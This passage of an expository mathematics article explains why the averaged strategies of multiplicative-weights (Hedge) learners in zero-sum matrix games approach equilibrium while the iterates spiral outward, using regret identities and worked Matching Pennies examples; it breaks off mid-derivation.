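# Averaged play of multiplicative-weights learners in repeated games, and its distance from equilibrium

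## What do the players do, and what counts as being near equilibrium?

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights or exponential weights, is a rule for repeatedly choosing from a fixed list of actions. After each round, the player multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with that action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When two players both use Hedge over many rounds of the same zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, their strategies may circle the game's equilibrium or drift away from it. The average of those strategies still approaches equilibrium, at a speed that depends on how strongly the players react to each round and on how the average weights the rounds.

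### Matrix games and their value

In a matrix game, each of two players picks one of finitely many actions without seeing the other's choice. The payments are given by a table $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. If the row player picks row $i$ and the column player picks column $j$, the column player pays the row player $A_{ij}$, so the row player wants a large entry and the column player a small one. All entries here lie between 0 and 1. Shifting and rescaling another table into that range doesn't change which strategies are good, but it does change the units of the errors.

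Matching Pennies is the standard small example. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player receives 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Row shows tails | 0 | 1 |

In every cell, one of the players would have done better by switching actions, so no pair of single actions is stable. Both players do better to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. If the row player uses the mixed strategy $x$ and the column player uses $y$, the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, the sum of $x_i A_{ij} y_j$ over all cells. The entries of $Ay$ are the row player's expected payoffs from each row against $y$, and the entries of $A^\top x$ are the column player's expected losses from each column against $x$.

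A Nash equilibrium, or simply equilibrium, is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

$$x^\top A y^* \;\le\; x^{*\top} A y^* \;\le\; x^{*\top} A y \qquad \text{for all } x, y.$$

In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2. Each action then has an expected payoff of 1/2, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

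Suppose now that the row player had to announce $x$ in advance. The column player would answer with the cheapest column, and the row player would get $\min_j (A^\top x)_j$. If the column player had to announce $y$ first, the row player would collect $\max_i (Ay)_i$. Moving second can only help, so one might expect the order to matter in some games. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 rules this out for every table:

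$$\max_x \min_j (A^\top x)_j \;=\; \min_y \max_i (Ay)_i \;=\; v.$$

The common number $v$ is the value of the game, which is 1/2 in Matching Pennies. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when $x$ attains the maximum on the left and $y$ attains the minimum in the middle. Since these are separate problems, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

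### The duality gap

Players who are still learning will rarely sit exactly at equilibrium, so one needs a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is the duality gap. For a pair $(\bar x, \bar y)$, with bars because the pair will mostly be an average, it is

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x, \bar y) \;=\; \max_i (A\bar y)_i \;-\; \min_j (A^\top \bar x)_j .$$

Adding and subtracting the expected payoff $\bar x^\top A \bar y$ splits the gap into what the row player could gain by switching to a best response and what the column player could save by doing the same. Neither amount can be negative, so the gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $(\bar x, \bar y)$ is an equilibrium.

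Take $\bar x = (0.7, 0.3)$ and $\bar y = (0.4, 0.6)$ in Matching Pennies, with the probability of heads listed first. Against $\bar y$, the row player earns 0.4 by playing heads and 0.6 by playing tails. Against $\bar x$, the column player loses 0.7 by playing heads and 0.3 by playing tails. The gap between the row player's best payoff and the column player's smallest loss is $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$. The expected payoff under $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ is $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.46$, so the row player could earn 0.14 more and the column player could lose 0.16 less.

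The gap of 0.3 can also be read, often more usefully, as the sum of how far each player's guarantee falls short of the value. A row player who commits to $\bar x$ is sure of at least 0.3 on average, 0.2 below the value, and a column player who commits to $\bar y$ loses at most 0.6 on average, 0.1 above it.

Measures of distance from equilibrium differ by a factor of up to two. Many papers use an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. A gap of $\varepsilon$ guarantees this, but an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium can have a gap of up to $2\varepsilon$.

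The gap measures error in payoffs, and it can be small even when the players' strategies are far from equilibrium strategies. For example, suppose a match in Matching Pennies pays 0.51 and a mismatch pays 0.49. The only equilibrium is still for both players to show heads half the time. If both always show heads, the gap is only $0.51 - 0.49 = 0.02$, but each strategy is as far as possible from the equilibrium strategy.

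Some games also have many equilibria, and then the relevant distance is to the nearest one. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) adds to Matching Pennies a third column that gives the row player 1/4 whichever row is played. The value falls to 1/4, and every row strategy that plays heads with probability between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes an equilibrium strategy. If the column player always picks the third column, the row player could keep changing strategy within that range forever while the gap stays at zero.

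### The Hedge update

Both players start from some mixed strategy that gives every action positive probability, usually the uniform one. In round $t$ they use $x_t$ and $y_t$, which are the iterates of the process. Each player then learns what every one of their actions would have earned or cost against the opponent's mixed strategy, and updates:

$$x_{t+1,i} = \frac{x_{t,i}\, e^{\eta_t (A y_t)_i}}{Z_t}, \qquad\quad y_{t+1,j} = \frac{y_{t,j}\, e^{-\eta_t (A^\top x_t)_j}}{W_t}.$$

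Here $x_{t,i}$ is the probability of row $i$ in round $t$, and $(Ay_t)_i$ is the payoff that row would have earned. The entries of $A$ are losses for the column player, hence the minus sign. The learning rate $\eta_t > 0$ sets how strongly one round's payoffs shift the probabilities. $Z_t$ and $W_t$ are the sums of the numerators over all actions, and dividing by them makes each player's probabilities sum to 1. Both players update from the same round's strategies, so neither sees the other's move first.

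In Matching Pennies, if both players start from the uniform strategy, both actions are worth 1/2 and get the same factor, so the strategies never change. This example instead uses the pair from above, $x_1 = (0.7, 0.3)$ and $y_1 = (0.4, 0.6)$, with $\eta_1 = 1$. The row player's payoffs are 0.4 for heads and 0.6 for tails, so the factors are $e^{0.4} \approx 1.492$ and $e^{0.6} \approx 1.822$. The products are $0.7 \times 1.492 \approx 1.044$ and $0.3 \times 1.822 \approx 0.547$. Dividing by their sum, $Z_1 \approx 1.591$, gives $x_2 \approx (0.656, 0.344)$. The column player's factors are $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.497$ and $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.741$. The products are 0.199 and 0.444, which sum to 0.643, so $y_2 \approx (0.309, 0.691)$.

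Rescaling does not affect the log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. For the row player, the log-ratio falls from $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.847$ before the update to $\ln(0.656/0.344) \approx 0.647$ after it. The change of $-0.2$ is exactly the learning rate times the difference in payoffs, $0.4 - 0.6$. The same rule holds for any two actions in any round, so a log-ratio is a running total of payoff differences.

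The column player has moved further from half and half, and the pair as a whole is worse than before: the gap has risen from 0.300 to 0.348. The weighted average is the other object to follow. It is the mean of the iterates with each round counted in proportion to its learning rate,

$$\bar x_T = \frac{1}{S_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t x_t, \qquad \bar y_T = \frac{1}{S_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t y_t, \qquad S_T = \eta_1 + \dots + \eta_T .$$

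When the learning rate is constant, this is the ordinary mean. With $\eta_2 = 1$ as well, the two rounds look like this:

| | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Round 2 | 0.656 | 0.309 | 0.348 |
| Average of both | 0.678 | 0.354 | 0.324 |

Two rounds are too few for averaging to help, because both iterates deviate from half and half in the same direction and their errors don't cancel.

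Regret measures how a player has done over time without any mention of equilibrium. It is how much more the best fixed action would have earned than the player did. For the row player,

$$\max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} (A y_t)_i \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top A y_t ,$$

and for the column player it is the total paid minus the total cost of the cheapest fixed column. If learning rates vary, each round enters with weight $\eta_t$. In the example the row player earned about 0.460 and then 0.440, while showing tails both times would have earned 1.291, so the regret is 0.391. The column player's is 0.257. Add the two and divide by the two rounds, and the result is 0.324, the gap of the averages. The same identity holds in every zero-sum game, and the convergence of the averages rests on it.

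Last comes relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Relative entropy is zero only when $p = q$, and it is not symmetric, so the order matters. It suits Hedge because it is built from log-ratios, which the update changes by addition. The relative entropies of the two players' strategies, measured from half and half, sum to about 0.108 in round 1 and 0.130 in round 2, another sign that the iterates are moving outward. The relative entropy of a distribution on $m$ actions against the uniform distribution is at most $\ln m$. This is why the error bounds for Hedge contain $L = \ln m + \ln n$, and why they grow so little when actions are added to a game.

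### Where the rule comes from

Averaging is older than Hedge. In a 1949 RAND memorandum, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, George Brown proposed solving games by simulated play, and in 1951 the procedure became known as fictitious play. In each round, a player picks the single best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Game theorists now usually have both players move at once, but Brown had them take turns, as *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) points out.

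Julia Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the frequencies converge to the set of equilibria in every zero-sum game, under either convention. The proof tracks the highest average payoff any row earns against the column player's past actions and the lowest average payoff any column allows against the row player's. The value of the game always lies between these two numbers, and their difference is the duality gap. Robinson showed by induction on the size of the table that the gap shrinks to zero, because if some row or column is never a best response over a long stretch, the players are playing a smaller game during that stretch. However, Moon proved that in games such as the three-column one above, the frequencies of a player who starts with no prior beliefs never settle on a single point.

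Fictitious play can also be very slow. Robinson's argument guarantees a gap of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds, and in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate of $t^{-1/2}$. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refuted this with a 10-by-10 game in which the gap falls no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed, for every whole number $k \ge 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player and a gap of order $t^{-1/k}$. With 20 actions per player ($k = 4$), the gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

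Multiplicative updates came from a different problem, prediction. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, considered a learner who must answer a series of yes-or-no questions using a pool of predictors, without knowing which are reliable. Every predictor starts with weight 1, and the learner follows the weighted vote. When the vote is wrong, the learner multiplies the weight of each predictor that erred by a fixed $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ is above zero, no single mistake eliminates a predictor. If the best of $N$ predictors makes $M$ mistakes, the learner makes at most $c(\log N + M)$ mistakes for some constant $c$.

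Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, replaced right-or-wrong outcomes with losses between 0 and 1, multiplied each weight by $\beta$ raised to the power of the loss, and named the resulting algorithm Hedge. Setting $\beta = e^{-\eta}$ gives the column player's update above. They showed that with a suitable $\beta$, the learner's average loss over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best of $N$ fixed choices by at most $O(\sqrt{(\ln N)/T})$, however an adversary picks the losses, a guarantee that fictitious play lacks.

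With a constant learning rate $\eta$, unrolling the update shows that the row player's next probability for row $i$ is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\eta G_i}$, where $G_i$ is the total that row $i$ would have earned so far. A player of fictitious play puts all probability on the row with the largest $G_i$, whereas a Hedge player shifts probability toward that row, and shifts more when $\eta$ is larger. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describe the method as "a soft version of fictitious play".

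Freund and Schapire applied multiplicative weights to matrix games in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) and again in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). In the 1996 paper, only one player learns, and the opponent plays the most damaging reply in each round. The averages of both players' strategies then approximately solve the game, and the argument also gives a short proof of the minimax theorem. A small change to this argument covers self-play, in which both players use the same learning rule. Daskalakis (2011) states in the lecture notes *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory* that the averages also form an approximate equilibrium when both players use multiplicative weights. Avramopoulos and Vasiloglou (2023) note in *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* that the iterates themselves may fail to converge under a fixed learning rate.

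## Why does the average approach equilibrium when the play itself does not?

In the Matching Pennies example above, the first update left the pair further from equilibrium, because the column player moved away from half and half by more than the row player moved toward it. The table continues the example with the same learning rate of 1.

| Round | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads | Relative entropy from equilibrium, both players | Gap of this round's strategies | Gap of the average so far |
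|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.108 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.311 | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.445 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.181 | 0.771 | 0.434 | 0.589 | 0.226 |
| 13 | 0.805 | 0.894 | 0.718 | 0.699 | 0.126 |
| 17 | 0.957 | 0.252 | 1.047 | 0.705 | 0.099 |

The two strategies move in a cycle. While the column player mostly shows tails, the row player shifts toward tails to match. Once the row player mostly shows tails, the column player shifts toward heads to avoid matching, and the row player follows. One cycle takes about sixteen rounds. In round 17, as in round 1, the row player favours heads and the column player favours tails, but both strategies are much further from half and half. Each player's average strategy has moved closer to half and half, because deviations toward heads in some rounds offset deviations toward tails in others.

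### From regret to the gap

The average does well because neither player falls far behind their best fixed action. Write each player's regret with round $t$ weighted by $\eta_t$:

$$R^x_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t (Ay_t)_i - \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t\, x_t^\top A y_t, \qquad R^y_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t\, x_t^\top A y_t - \min_j \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t (A^\top x_t)_j .$$

The sum $\sum_t \eta_t\, x_t^\top A y_t$ is what the row player actually collected, and it appears in $R^x_T$ with a minus sign. The column player paid exactly that amount, so it appears in $R^y_T$ with a plus sign. When the two regrets are added, it drops out:

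$$R^x_T + R^y_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t (Ay_t)_i - \min_j \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t (A^\top x_t)_j .$$

The second step uses the fact that expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. Adding up the payoffs against $y_1, \dots, y_T$ gives the same result as taking the payoffs against the sum of those strategies, so $\sum_t \eta_t A y_t = A \sum_t \eta_t y_t = S_T\, A\bar y_T$, and likewise $\sum_t \eta_t A^\top x_t = S_T\, A^\top \bar x_T$. Therefore

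$$R^x_T + R^y_T \;=\; S_T\Big(\max_i (A\bar y_T)_i - \min_j (A^\top \bar x_T)_j\Big) \;=\; S_T \,\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T).$$

This is an equality, so the regrets give the gap exactly, not just a bound on it. We can check this with unequal weights by setting $\eta_2 = 1/2$ in the first two rounds of the example. The weighted regrets are then 0.265 and 0.208. Their sum divided by $S_2 = 1.5$ is 0.316, which is also the gap of the weighted averages.

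The derivation doesn't depend on Hedge, so the identity holds for any two sequences of strategies, including those of fictitious play. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimism Without Regularization* that a fictitious player's regret can grow in proportion to $T$ against an adversary. But when two such players face each other in a zero-sum game, the sum of their regrets grows more slowly than $T$, which is equivalent to Robinson's convergence theorem.

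The argument also extends beyond matrix games. *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2024) uses the weighted identity for games with several moves, where the expected payoff is still $x^\top A y$ if strategies are written in sequence form. If the payoff is only convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, averaging never hurts the players, and the equality becomes an upper bound on the gap. *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* (2021) uses this argument for learners whose feedback arrives late, and weights the average by the learning rates, as here.

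### Both players must weight the rounds alike

The cancellation works only if each round has the same weight in both players' regrets. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (2018) ensures this by giving each round a single importance weight and using it to define both regrets. If the players set their learning rates independently, the weights may differ, because Hedge naturally bounds each player's regret weighted by that player's own rates.

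Suppose the row player's weights are $a_t$ and the column player's are $b_t$, with totals $a$ and $b$. The row player's regret compares payoffs against the column player's past strategies, so it yields an average $\bar y$ weighted by $a_t$. The column player's regret yields an average $\bar x$ weighted by $b_t$. Repeating the steps above leaves an extra term:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x, \bar y) = \frac{R^x}{a} + \frac{R^y}{b} + \left(\frac{1}{a}\sum_t a_t\, x_t^\top A y_t - \frac{1}{b}\sum_t b_t\, x_t^\top A y_t\right).$$

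The bracket is the difference between two averages of the same payoffs. It is zero if $b_t$ is a fixed multiple of $a_t$, as happens when the two players have different but constant learning rates. If the ratio $b_t/a_t$ changes from round to round, the bracket can be large.

If the players weight the rounds differently, the gap can be large even when both have little regret. An extreme example in Matching Pennies, with strategies chosen by hand, has the row player always show heads while the column player alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. The row player puts 99% of the weight on the odd rounds, and the column player puts 99% on the even ones. The row player has no weighted regret, since heads was the best action against the column player's weighted play, and the column player's average regret is 0.01. Yet $\bar x$ is always heads and $\bar y$ is heads 99% of the time,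 which gives a gap of 0.99, almost the largest possible. The regrets account for 0.01 of this gap, and the bracket accounts for the other 0.98.

Algorithms that adapt their weights during play must therefore adapt them jointly. In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, Zhang (2026) computes each round's weight from both players' strategies and has both players use it, so that the payoffs keep cancelling.

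### A proof of the minimax theorem

So far we have relied on von Neumann's theorem to guarantee that the game has a value. The identity implies that the existence of a low-regret learning rule is enough to prove that theorem.

One half is elementary. For any $x$ and $y$, the expected payoff $x^\top A y$ is at least $\min_j (A^\top x)_j$ and at most $\max_i (Ay)_i$, so $\max_x \min_j (A^\top x)_j \le \min_y \max_i (Ay)_i$. For the other half, let both players run Hedge. The average $\bar x_T$ is one of the strategies over which the left side is maximised, and $\bar y_T$ is one of those over which the right side is minimised. Hence

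$$0 \;\le\; \min_y \max_i (Ay)_i - \max_x \min_j (A^\top x)_j \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T, \bar y_T) \;=\; \frac{R^x_T + R^y_T}{S_T}.$$

The quantity in the middle depends only on the game, not on $T$. With suitable learning rates, the right side falls below any positive number as $T$ grows (the next section gives its size). The middle must then be zero, which is the theorem. The argument is not circular, because the bound on Hedge's regret holds for arbitrary sequences of payoffs and its proof does not use the value of a game.

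In Freund and Schapire's version, only the row player runs Hedge, at a constant rate, and the column player answers each $x_t$ with the strategy $y_t$ that minimises the row player's payoff. Let $\Delta_T$ be the bound on the row player's average regret. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_x \min_y x^\top A y \;&\ge\; \min_y \bar x_T^\top A y \;\ge\; \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \min_y x_t^\top A y \;=\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t \\
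&\ge\; \max_x x^\top A \bar y_T - \Delta_T \;\ge\; \min_y \max_x x^\top A y - \Delta_T .
\end{aligned}$$

The second inequality holds because a column player who can pick a new reply every round does at least as well as one who must use the same reply throughout. The third is the regret bound. The chain gives more than the theorem, because cutting it short at either end shows that $\bar x_T$ guarantees the row player at least $v - \Delta_T$ and that $\bar y_T$ holds the row player to at most $v + \Delta_T$. A best reply can always be a single column, so $\bar y_T$ uses at most $T$ columns, which is useful when a game has too many columns to list.

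When both players have low regret, their average payoffs over a long run are also close to the value of the game, however much their strategies swing. Against any $\bar y_T$ some row earns at least $v$, so the row player's weighted average payoff over the $T$ rounds is at least $v - R^x_T/S_T$. By the same reasoning for the column player, it is at most $v + R^y_T/S_T$. As shown below, this also prevents the strategies from settling.

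### Why the strategies spiral outward

An equilibrium is fully mixed, or interior, if it gives every action of both players positive probability. In such an equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, each player's actions are all equally good against the opponent's strategy. No row can earn more than $v$ against $y^*$, and the average of the rows' payoffs, weighted by $x^*$, is exactly $v$. Since all the weights are positive, every row must earn exactly $v$. Similarly, every column gives the row player exactly $v$ against $x^*$. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) also proves the converse: if each player's strategy makes all of the opponent's actions equally good, the two strategies form an equilibrium.

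Now measure the distance from equilibrium by the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(x^*\|x_t) + \mathrm{KL}(y^*\|y_t)$. The Hedge update gives $\ln(x_{t,i}/x_{t+1,i}) = \ln Z_t - \eta_t (Ay_t)_i$ for each row. Averaging over the rows with the probabilities in $x^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(x^*\|x_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(x^*\|x_t) \;=\; \ln Z_t - \eta_t\, x^{*\top} A y_t \;=\; \ln Z_t - \eta_t v,$$

where the last step uses the fact that every column costs $v$ against $x^*$. The rescaling factor $Z_t$ is the average of $e^{\eta_t (Ay_t)_i}$ over the row player's current strategy. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\ln Z_t \ge \eta_t\, x_t^\top A y_t$.

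For the column player, the same calculation gives a change of $\ln W_t + \eta_t v$, and Jensen's inequality gives $\ln W_t \ge -\eta_t\, x_t^\top A y_t$. The row player's change is thus at least $\eta_t (x_t^\top A y_t - v)$, and the column player's is at least $\eta_t (v - x_t^\top A y_t)$. These bounds sum to zero, so the total relative entropy never falls. It stays the same only if each player's actions all currently have equal payoffs, which by the converse above happens only at an equilibrium. From any other starting point, the players move further from equilibrium every round.

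The same cancellation of payoffs that brings the average toward equilibrium pushes the iterates away from it. One player can move closer to equilibrium in a given round, but the opponent always moves away by at least as much.

*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) shows how fast the distance grows. It allows each player a different constant rate, and divides each player's relative entropy by that player's rate so that the payoffs still cancel. The growth per round is then proportional, within a factor of four, to the variance of the update factors across each player's actions. For a small rate $\eta$, the relative entropy rises by about $\eta^2/2$ times the sum of the two players' payoff variances. In round 1 of the example, the variances are 0.0084 and 0.0384, so the predicted rise is 0.0234. The actual rise is 0.0229, so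 the estimate is close even though the rate of 1 is not small.

A smaller learning rate therefore slows the spiral without stopping it. Halving the rate cuts the growth per round to about a quarter, but a circuit then takes twice as many rounds, so the growth per circuit is only halved.

As the step size shrinks to zero, Hedge becomes a continuous process called the replicator dynamic. The total relative entropy stays constant along it, and when the equilibrium is fully mixed, the players orbit it without drifting in or out. Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain geometrically why Hedge behaves differently. In the space of accumulated payoffs, the level sets of the relative entropy are like the contour lines of a bowl, and the continuous process moves along one of them. Hedge takes a finite straight step in the same direction, tangent to the contour, and because the bowl is convex, the step ends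 higher up, where the relative entropy is larger. Optimistic Hedge, which corrects each step with the change in the latest payoffs, moves downhill instead, and its iterates converge when the equilibrium is unique.

### Drift to the boundary, and back again

Growth in relative entropy alone does not show where the strategies go, since the increases might shrink and add up to a finite amount. Cheung rules this out for games with a fully mixed equilibrium and constant learning rates. If relative entropy stayed bounded, every probability would stay above some positive level, and play would remain in a closed region that contains no equilibrium. The variance has a positive minimum on such a region, so relative entropy would rise by at least a fixed amount in every round, which contradicts the bound. Hence, for any threshold $\delta > 0$, there is a round after which at least one action always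 has probability below $\delta$, though which action that is may change.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion for a wider class of cases, including learning rates that decrease over time and other learning rules of the same family. In games with no fully mixed equilibrium, they show that play converges to the smallest set of the form "any mixture of these rows, any mixture of these columns" that contains all the equilibria, and that within this set the strategies again move away from equilibrium. But if the only equilibrium is a pair of single actions, the set is a single point, so the strategies converge to equilibrium.

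Play that approaches the boundary need not settle there. Consider a game whose unique equilibrium is fully mixed, and let $\theta$ be the smallest amount by which removing a single action would hurt the player who loses it. In Matching Pennies $\theta = 1/2$, since a player left with only one side of the coin loses every round. Cheung proves that if both learning rates are below $\theta/7$, the probabilities of at least two actions drop below any given positive level infinitely often and climb back to $\theta/7$ or more infinitely often. In Matching Pennies, $\theta/7$ is 1/14, or about 7%.

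The proof uses long-run payoffs. Suppose an action's probability fell to nearly zero and never recovered. From then on the players would in effect be playing the smaller game without that action, so their average payoff would approach that game's value, up to an error set by the learning rates. But the average payoff over the whole run must also be close to the original game's value, and a finite number of early rounds cannot make up the difference. With small enough learning rates, these two requirements contradict each other, so the action's probability must rise again. The low regret that brings the averages close to equilibrium therefore also keeps the strategies moving.

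Cheung leaves open whether all the probabilities fluctuate in this way or only some of them. The argument also doesn't extend to networks of more than two players, because it relies on properties of the value that only two-player zero-sum games are known to have.

### What the guarantee covers

The identity applies only to the average strategies $\bar x_T$ and $\bar y_T$. In round 17 of the example, the row player shows heads with probability 0.957. A column player who knew this could show tails and lose only 0.043 on average, well below the game's value of 0.5. The row player's average strategy over the 17 rounds shows heads with probability 0.547, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.453 against any opponent. Anyone using Hedge to solve a game must therefore keep a running average of the strategies and use it instead of the final ones.

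A player can also play the average strategy without computing it, by drawing one past round at random, with probability proportional to its learning rate, and playing that round's strategy. To an opponent who doesn't know which round was drawn, this is equivalent to facing $\bar x_T$. The two players must draw independently. If they share a draw, they replay a round from the history, and their choices are correlated in a way that the gap of the averages does not describe.

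If the aim is to compute a good strategy and use it afterwards, only the average needs to be close to equilibrium. But Zhang points out that players who compete while they learn need guarantees on their current strategies, because an opponent can exploit those even when the average of past play is close to equilibrium.

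## What fixes the exact size of the error?

The gap of the weighted averages equals the sum of the two players' weighted regrets divided by $S_T$, whatever rules the players follow. If both use Hedge, each regret has an exact formula that contains the logarithm of the factor by which one action's probability has grown since round 1, plus a small non-negative correction for every round. The standard error bounds come from estimating those two parts.

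### Log-ratios and payoffs against the average

In each round, as the first section showed, the log-ratio of two rows $i$ and $k$ changes by $\eta_t\big((Ay_t)_i - (Ay_t)_k\big)$. Over rounds 1 to $T$, the weighted payoffs add up to $S_T$ times the payoffs against $\bar y_T$, which gives the pairwise identity:

$$\ln\frac{x_{T+1,i}}{x_{T+1,k}} - \ln\frac{x_{1,i}}{x_{1,k}} = S_T\big((A\bar y_T)_i - (A\bar y_T)_k\big).$$

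For two columns, the right side is $-S_T$ times the difference of their costs against $\bar x_T$. The average must weight each round by its learning rate, because the log-ratio multiplies the round's payoffs by that rate. *Evolution toward a Nash equilibrium* (Avramopoulos, 2020) derives the identity this way for a constant rate and a uniform start. The derivation doesn't assume that the game is zero-sum or that the opponent uses Hedge.

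The row player's next strategy therefore depends on the past only through the starting strategy, $S_T$ and the column player's average, so the order in which the column player used its strategies doesn't matter. If one row earns 0.1 more than another against $\bar y_T$, and $S_T = 100$, the ratio of the better row's probability to the other's has grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the log-ratios have changed by much less than $S_T$, all rows earn nearly the same against the average.

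In Matching Pennies the identity determines the averages themselves. Call the log-ratio of heads to tails a player's log-odds, and let $D^x$ and $D^y$ be the changes in the row and column players' log-odds from round 1 to round $T+1$. Against $\bar y_T$, heads earns the row player $2\bar y_H - 1$ more than tails, where $\bar y_H$ is the column player's average probability of heads. Writing $\bar x_H$ for the row player's,

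$$\bar y_H = \frac12 + \frac{D^x}{2S_T}, \qquad \bar x_H = \frac12 - \frac{D^y}{2S_T}, \qquad \mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T) = \frac{|D^x| + |D^y|}{2S_T}.$$

In the 17-round example of the previous section, the row player's log-odds rise from 0.85 in round 1 to 3.10 in round 17, and the column player's fall from −0.41 to −1.09. These changes give the gap of the average over the first sixteen rounds as $(2.26 + 0.68)/32 \approx 0.092$, without adding up the sixteen iterates. The strategies in round 17 have a much larger gap of 0.705.

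The pairwise identity also gives each player's own share of the gap. Suppose the row player starts from the uniform strategy. The row with the highest probability in round $T+1$ is then a best response to $\bar y_T$. Averaging the identity over the other row $k$, with the probabilities in $\bar x_T$, gives what the row player could gain by switching from $\bar x_T$ to that best response:

$$\max_i (A\bar y_T)_i - \bar x_T^\top A \bar y_T = \frac{1}{S_T}\sum_k \bar x_{T,k}\, \ln\frac{\max_i x_{T+1,i}}{x_{T+1,k}}.$$

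A row adds to the error if it has a large share of the average but a small probability now. For example, if a row has a 30% share of the average and its probability has fallen to one in a million, while another row's probability is close to 1, it adds $0.3 \times 13.8 / S_T$, which is about 0.004 when $S_T = 1000$. Avramopoulos used the slightly weaker inequality in which 1 replaces the largest probability. Neither version limits the error by itself, because the logarithms could still grow as fast as $S_T$. Ruling that out requires using the players' actual payoffs.

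### The curvature term

For a single row, the rescaling factor stays in the equation. Adding up the logarithms of the update gives

$$\ln\frac{x_{T+1,i}}{x_{1,i}} = \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t (Ay_t)_i - \sum_{t=1}^T \ln Z_t .$$

If every row earned the same payoff $g$ in round $t$, then $Z_t$ would be $e^{\eta_t g}$ and $\ln Z_t/\eta_t$ would be exactly $g$. When payoffs differ, $\ln Z_t/\eta_t$ is a kind of average that gives extra weight to the larger ones. The curvature term is the amount by which it exceeds the ordinary expected payoff:

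$$\delta^x_t = \frac{\ln Z_t}{\eta_t} - x_t^\top A y_t, \qquad\quad \delta^y_t = \frac{\ln W_t}{\eta_t} + x_t^\top A y_t .$$

The column player's version has a plus sign because the entries of $A$ are losses for that player. Suppose the row player in Matching Pennies plays heads half the time and the column player always shows heads, so the two rows earn 1 and 0. If $\eta_t = 1$, then $\ln Z_t = \ln\frac{e+1}{2} \approx 0.620$ and the expected payoff is 0.5, so the curvature term is about $0.620 - 0.5 = 0.120$.

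Replacing $\ln Z_t$ by $\eta_t (x_t^\top A y_t + \delta^x_t)$ and rearranging gives the regret identity:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t\big((Ay_t)_i - x_t^\top A y_t\big) = \ln\frac{x_{T+1,i}}{x_{1,i}} + \sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t\,\delta^x_t .$$

The left side is the player's weighted regret against always playing row $i$. The logarithm on the right measures how much that row's probability has grown, and it can't exceed $\ln(1/x_{1,i})$ because no probability is above 1. With a uniform start, this bound is $\ln m$, however long the game lasts.

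Learning theorists call the curvature term the mixability gap. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) defines it, for a learner facing losses, as Hedge's expected loss minus the "mix loss", which is $-1/\eta$ times the logarithm of the rescaling factor. With a constant learning rate, Hedge's regret is the regret measured in mix loss plus the sum of the mixability gaps. Multiplying these two terms by $\eta$ gives the two parts on the right of the regret identity.

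The curvature term also measures how far the strategy moves. The previous section averaged the logarithm of the update over rows with the probabilities in $x^*$. With the probabilities in $x_t$ instead, the same calculation yields

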